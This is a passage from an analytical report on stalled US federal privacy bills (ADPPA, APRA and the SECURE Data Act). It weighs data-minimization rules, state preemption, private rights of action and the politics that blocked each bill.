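Californians for Consumer Privacy thought EPIC had overrated ADPPA's limits. In a July 2022 chart, EPIC called ADPPA stronger than California's law on data minimization because ADPPA's restrictions were more detailed. In its rebuttal, the group called the two "roughly equivalent" and pointed out that ADPPA listed targeted advertising as one of its purposes. It feared that the advertising industry would cite that listing as Congress's approval of its whole business.

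The objection is correct about the text, but other parts of the bill limited its effect. For targeted advertising, companies could use only data they had lawfully collected, had to offer an opt-out and could not target anyone they knew to be under 17. Targeted advertising was not among the 14 purposes for which companies could use sensitive data, and ADPPA counted a person's browsing across websites as sensitive, so companies could not use those browsing records for ads, as EPIC noted in its chart. That would have removed much of the data that targeted advertising depends on.

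The group also called the permission to improve a product "a huge loophole", since it applied even to sensitive data. It gave the example of a pregnancy app that shares data with Facebook to "improve" its service. That example is weak because ADPPA separately required consent to transfer sensitive data to a third party, with narrow exceptions. The group's other example, Instagram sharing ordinary user data to improve its service, is better. People could not opt out of transfers for that purpose, so their only protection would have been the requirement that the transfer be reasonably necessary and proportionate. The loophole was probably widest for work inside a company, including AI training, which involves no transfer.

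The two groups also disagreed about sensitive data. EPIC rated ADPPA higher because California applied its extra protections only when a business used the data to infer things about a person. Californians for Consumer Privacy replied that EPIC had overlooked another provision that addressed this. It also noted that ADPPA's list of sensitive data left out sexual orientation. The list included information about sexual behavior, but a person's orientation can be revealing even without a record of behavior. The SECURE Data Act counts sexual orientation as sensitive data.

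Other critics worried that minimization would block valuable uses of data. Francis warned that a strict reading of APRA's first draft could curtail public-interest research. This was fixable, since ADPPA had already listed public or peer-reviewed research as a permitted purpose if it was in the public interest and followed the rules protecting human subjects.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued more broadly in its *Review of the Proposed American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) that minimization limits innovation by reducing access to data and constraining its use. The review did not estimate the size of this effect. Still, a company often can't know in advance which data will be useful, and a rule tied to what the customer requested makes it harder to find out.

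Fitzgerald gave a partial answer in 2022, when she said many companies already followed minimization rules for users in Europe. But the European rule she quoted ties necessity to a company's purposes for processing data. Its wording is closer to section 3(a) of the SECURE Data Act than to ADPPA, although European law also requires a legal basis for each use. Companies' experience in Europe is therefore weak evidence that they could easily comply with ADPPA's stricter rule.

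### The rule moves to the states

After ADPPA expired, EPIC rewrote it as a model bill for state legislatures, the State Data Privacy and Protection Act. Announcing it in 2023, Fitzgerald wrote that states could take advantage of the negotiations that had produced the federal text. The model kept ADPPA's minimization rule and its "strictly necessary" standard for sensitive data.

Maryland passed a law with both standards in 2024. Fitzgerald traces its minimization language to ADPPA. Francis, who is independent of EPIC, also saw ADPPA's framework in the law and in bills then under consideration in Maine, Vermont and Michigan. Maryland went further than ADPPA by banning the sale of sensitive data, so the soccer app could not sell the parent's location there even with consent.

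Connecticut's law had a rule much like section 3(a) of the SECURE Data Act. Fitzgerald told Congress that the state's attorney general, in an April 2025 report on enforcing the law, called the rule an "exploitable standard". The attorney general wrote that businesses could justify collecting data they did not need by disclosing it in notices that are often "bulky, confusing, or worse, misleading", and he asked legislators to adopt Maryland's approach. His view deserves more weight than an advocacy group's because his office enforces the rule, though the passage Fitzgerald quoted does not show how often companies exploit it.

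There has been little time to see whether Maryland's rule works better. The law took effect on October 1, 2025, but does not apply to data processing before April 1, 2026. When Fitzgerald recommended it to Congress in June 2026, its limits had applied to companies for about two months.

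## Weighing the override of state law, and why the bills stalled

Maryland could ban the sale of sensitive data in 2024 only because ADPPA had failed. ADPPA allowed some such sales with the person's consent, and it would probably have overridden a stricter state rule. Whether a national law is worth losing stricter state rules depends on how much state law it would override and what people would get in return.

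### How much state law each bill would override

In the text that U.S. Congress printed in December 2022, section 404 of ADPPA barred states from adopting or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions of this Act". It listed 19 exceptions. States could keep their civil rights laws, their general consumer protection laws and their rules on matters such as facial recognition, wiretapping, health records and data breach notices. One exception named Illinois's biometric and genetic privacy acts, and another named the part of California's law that lets people sue after a data breach.

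According to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, the Supreme Court has read wording similar to "covered by" to override a state law only if federal law "substantially subsume[s]" its subject. Even under this narrow reading, ADPPA would have replaced California's opt-out from data sales and its rights to see, correct and delete data with federal versions. California's privacy agency would have lost its power to write rules on those subjects, but it could have enforced ADPPA.

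EFF, a digital rights group, warned that the clause also endangered state rules on genetic data, broadband privacy and biometric data other than face recognition. The think tank ITIF, by contrast, argued in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Review Part 1* that preemption should be much broader and that the special treatment of Illinois and California "reeks of backroom dealing".

APRA's first draft kept the "covered by" wording and most of the exceptions. It added a statement that Congress intended to create a uniform national standard, which might have led courts to read the clause more broadly. It also dropped the exception for Illinois's biometric law, though people could still claim that law's fixed damages for violations that took place mainly in Illinois.

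The SECURE Data Act would go much further, overriding any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*.

| | ADPPA | APRA, first draft | SECURE Data Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws overridden | Those "covered by" the bill, with exceptions | Those "covered by" the bill, with exceptions | Any that "relates to" the bill |
| Illinois's biometric law | Preserved | Overridden, but its fixed damages kept | Probably overridden |
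| Private right of action | Yes, but not for the general minimization rule | Yes, but not for the minimization rules | None |

### The compromise right to sue

ADPPA would have let the parent in the soccer example sue over the all-day location tracking because location is sensitive data. The right to sue would have begun about two and a half years after the bill became law and covered only violations from then on. The parent first had to notify the FTC and the state attorney general, who had 60 days to decide whether to join the case. To get a court order against the tracking, the parent also had to give the company 45 days to stop. If the company stopped in time, the court could dismiss that request, but the parent could still seek damages for the earlier tracking.

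Those damages might be close to zero, because the parent would have to prove a loss. The app's terms might also require private arbitration. ADPPA voided arbitration clauses only for people under 18 and for claims about gender-based violence, partner violence or physical harm. So the boy could have gone to court over his own data, but his parent might have had to arbitrate.

APRA also let people seek actual damages and court orders. It was somewhat tougher than ADPPA on arbitration clauses, because it also voided them for claims of serious harm, such as a financial loss of at least $10,000.

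Californians for Consumer Privacy called ADPPA's right to sue "a Private Right of Action in name only". The group preferred California's, which covers only data breaches but lets victims recover $100 to $750 each without proving harm. At that rate, a breach affecting 300,000 Californians could cost a company at least $30 million. Under ADPPA, victims would have had to show that that particular breach caused their loss, which is often impossible.

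But Californians would not have had to choose, because ADPPA preserved the right to sue over breaches under California law. The group's narrower objection was that ADPPA preserved only the older version of that right, which California had since extended to genetic data. The group was wrong to suggest that most companies could escape all liability by fixing a violation after a complaint, since a fix didn't end a claim for damages.

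### EPIC's argument for accepting preemption

EPIC preferred a federal law that set a minimum and let states go further, but it saw no chance of passing a strong bill on those terms. In August 2022, Fitzgerald and Butler concluded that the realistic alternative to ADPPA was the status quo, in which most states had no online privacy protections.

They still thought Congress should never pass a weak privacy law, even one that left state laws in place, because it would undermine enforcement. They thought any law that overrode state laws also had to be stronger than those laws and able to last.

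They believed ADPPA met this test because it was stronger than California's law in several key areas and about equal in most others, and minor amendments could fix the rest. It would also protect more than 330 million people, while California's law directly protected 39 million.

They gave much more evidence that ADPPA was strong than that it would last. Even Brookings, which favored the bill, thought California's law might adapt better to new technology. California's agency could write rules on many subjects, while ADPPA let the FTC write them only on specific ones.

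### The comparison chart and the rebuttal

The verdicts in EPIC's chart and in the rebuttal by Californians for Consumer Privacy were very different. On the 24 topics that EPIC assessed, they add up roughly as follows:

| | ADPPA stronger | Roughly equal | California stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Californians for Consumer Privacy | 2 | 7 | 15 |

These totals are a poor guide to which law was better, because they count the language of a privacy notice as much as the right to sue. Looking at the individual disputes is more useful.

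Californians for Consumer Privacy said ADPPA would not cover phone carriers that sell location data to government agencies, because it excluded companies that provide services to governments. Brookings replied that the final text excluded a company only to the extent that it acted on a government's behalf and at its direction. A carrier selling its own customers' data does neither, so Brookings seems to be right.

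The group's argument about funding was stronger. ADPPA authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for the FTC, which did not guarantee any money. California's agency has a budget that rises with inflation and that legislators cannot cut. The group estimated that the FTC would need $100 million a year to match the California agency's funding per person.

California's legislature can amend the state's privacy law only in ways that further its privacy purpose, so weakening it would take another ballot measure. Congress could have weakened ADPPA by an ordinary vote, and states could not have responded with their own laws on the same subjects. The group considered this difference the most important in the debate, and EPIC agreed that California's law was stronger on this point.

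Fitzgerald and Butler conceded that federal law has no equivalent protection. But they argued that blocking ADPPA would not keep California's law safe, because a future Congress could still override it with something weaker. The SECURE Data Act is an attempt at such an override.

If Congress had passed ADPPA and later weakened it, few state laws would have been left to fall back on. Today, a weak federal bill would have to overcome opposition from officials and residents of the 22 states with their own laws. But people in the other 28 states have gone without the protections ADPPA would have given them.

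The two sides also disagreed about precedent. Californians for Consumer Privacy pointed out that federal health and financial privacy laws set minimum standards that states can exceed. Brookings replied that those laws cover single sectors, and that it is much harder to judge whether a state law is "stronger" when the state and federal laws both cover nearly everything. The disagreement over EPIC's chart somewhat supports Brookings's point. Both sides cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets states go further on some subjects and overrides state law on others.

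### The case for one national rule

Businesses wanted preemption mainly to avoid complying with many different laws. At the June 2026 hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that 21 of the 22 state laws share a core structure. But states had amended them at least 30 times, and she argued that companies should not have to track "50 moving goalposts". Her testimony appears in Hendrix's transcript, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (2026).

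Ashli Watts, the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said the patchwork of state privacy laws hurts small businesses most because few have in-house lawyers. She cited a survey in which nearly two-thirds of small businesses worried about the cost of complying with different state laws, and an estimate that the patchwork could cost the economy $1 trillion. That figure appears to come from a 2022 ITIF projection, which covered ten years and assumed that all 50 states would pass laws.

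The problem is real but probably smaller for the corner store than Watts suggested. California's law, for example, covers only businesses that have more than $25 million in revenue, handle data on 100,000 consumers or make at least half their revenue from selling data. And if 21 laws are as similar as Goodloe said, complying with all of them should cost much less than if they were unrelated.

Fitzgerald argued that a strong federal floor would solve most of the problem, because a company that met it would already satisfy most state laws. She noted that existing federal floors had not led to a wave of stricter state laws. That is encouraging, but those federal laws cover narrower subjects, and states have been much more active on general privacy. A company that wants complete certainty needs a ceiling, but it can be a strong one, and ADPPA would also have given businesses a mostly uniform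 rule.

### Why ADPPA stalled in 2022

ADPPA met opposition in the Senate before the House committee had approved it. On June 22, 2022, Cantwell said she was not close to supporting it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* (2022). She wanted limits on forced arbitration and a broader right to sue, both of which directly affect the soccer parent's problem. Pallone replied in a memo, quoted by The Washington Times (2022), that the bill already had "three means of enforcement": the FTC, the states and private lawsuits.

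Cantwell also said that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had ruled out bringing the bill to a vote. But Schumer's office said he supported a bill that the leaders of both parties on both committees agreed to, according to Communications Daily's *Cantwell* (2022). Cantwell was one of those four leaders, so this effectively gave her a veto.

In the House, the opposition came mainly from California. At the July markup, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed letting states keep any law that protected consumers better than ADPPA. Only Californians voted for her amendment. Schakowsky, one of ADPPA's sponsors, called it "a poison pill" because it would have undone the deal with Republicans. Pepper reports in *House Committee Advances Bipartisan Federal Data Privacy Bill to Full Chamber* that Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, another California Democrat, then cast the only two votes against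 the bill.

California's attorney general and nine others had also asked Congress for a floor, so that states could respond to new technology. In an August letter to House leaders, *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote that ADPPA would "significantly weaken" Californians' privacy. The agency had its own powers at stake, but it also knew the state's law better than most.

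At the start of September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, sided with California, saying its privacy laws "must continue to protect Californians", according to the IAPP's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. She also promised to work with Pallone on a solution. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement a "potential death knell".

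Cantwell's and Pelosi's objections are well documented. Pelosi's objection probably kept the bill off the House floor. This is an inference, but a strong one, because the Speaker largely controls which bills get a vote and Brookings expected this one to pass if she allowed it. It's much less certain that ADPPA would have become law without her objection. A large House majority might have pressured Cantwell, but she had been asking for stronger enforcement since June.

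### The canceled markup of 2024

With Cantwell as a co-author of APRA, the main obstacle this time was House Republican leaders, who objected in particular to the private right of action. State officials still opposed preemption. In May 2024, a coalition of attorneys general, again led by California's, urged Congress to make APRA a minimum standard that states could exceed.

The bill lost the support of many civil rights and privacy groups when its civil rights section was deleted in June after pushback from House Republicans. The deletion did not win over the Republican leaders. According to Wikipedia's article on APRA, the committee canceled the June 27 markup amid signals that those leaders would block the bill even if the committee approved it.

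The deletion, the groups' protests and the cancellation are on the public record. The link between the leaders' opposition and the cancellation is less certain, because it rests on reported signals. That link is consistent with Representative Joyce's statement at the 2026 hearing that agreement in the previous Congress had not been easy "even among members on the same side of the aisle".

Losing civil rights groups' support probably made the bill harder to pass, but it explains the timing less well, because the sponsors introduced the weakened bill even after the groups had objected. APRA expired with that Congress in January 2025.

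### The SECURE Data Act as a test of EPIC's rule

After APRA failed, House Republicans set up a working group to find a bill they could agree on among themselves. Joyce and eight other Republicans introduced the result, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on April 21, 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of data sales, targeted advertising and some profiling. It would also create a national registry of data brokers.

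The bill has no private right of action. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, but they would have to give a company 45 days to fix any violation before suing. The soccer app could therefore track parents unlawfully for years, stop when it received a notice and pay no penalty.

In her testimony on June 3, Fitzgerald applied much the same test EPIC used in 2022. She argued that the bill was weaker than existing state laws but would override more of them, which made it "worse than no federal privacy law". For example, twelve states require companies to honor a browser setting that opts people out of data sales and targeted ads on every site they visit. The bill would instead give the Secretary of Commerce three years to report on whether such a tool is feasible, although browsers and websites already use one.

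Since January 2026, California has also had a tool that lets people ask all registered data brokers to delete their data in a single request. More than 280,000 people had used it by April, according to CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy agency. ADPPA would have created a similar national tool. Pallone told the hearing that the SECURE Data Act would take California's away.

It's hard to predict how many other laws the bill would override. Fitzgerald quoted the Supreme Court calling "related to" clauses "deliberately expansive", and EPIC listed hundreds of laws that it thought could be at risk, including those on robocalls and children's online safety. But the Court later stopped reading the phrase so literally in cases about employee benefits, where federal law has a similar clause. EPIC's list is therefore better read as laws that companies could challenge than as laws that would be overridden.

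Fitzgerald also overstated her case when she said the bill was weaker than "the weakest state law", because elsewhere in the same testimony she called it weaker than "nearly every one" of the state laws.

Supporters of the SECURE Data Act pointed to people in states without a comprehensive privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's chairman, called it "unacceptable" that millions of Americans live in such states. EPIC had made a similar argument for ADPPA in 2022. The SECURE Data Act would probably be an improvement for people in those states, at least at first, but it would probably be a loss for people in California or Maryland. Fitzgerald's claim that the bill is worse than nothing depends partly on what the remaining states might otherwise do, because the bill would stop them from passing something better.

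Supporters also described the bill as a proven bipartisan model. Watts said Kentucky's very similar law had passed unanimously after her group brought businesses and consumers together. But Fitzgerald quoted Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator who had proposed a stronger bill, as saying that the Kentucky Chamber and large companies had demanded that his bill not advance. The unanimous vote shows that legislators accepted the final law, but not that it protects consumers well.

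LaCasse reported in *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress* that all the Democrats who spoke criticized the bill and that California's privacy agency joined 18 state attorneys general in opposing it. Pallone said he still hoped for a compromise like the earlier ones.

As of December 2026, the SECURE Data Act is still in committee. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no formal action since its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees in April. If the House and Senate don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire as ADPPA and APRA did.
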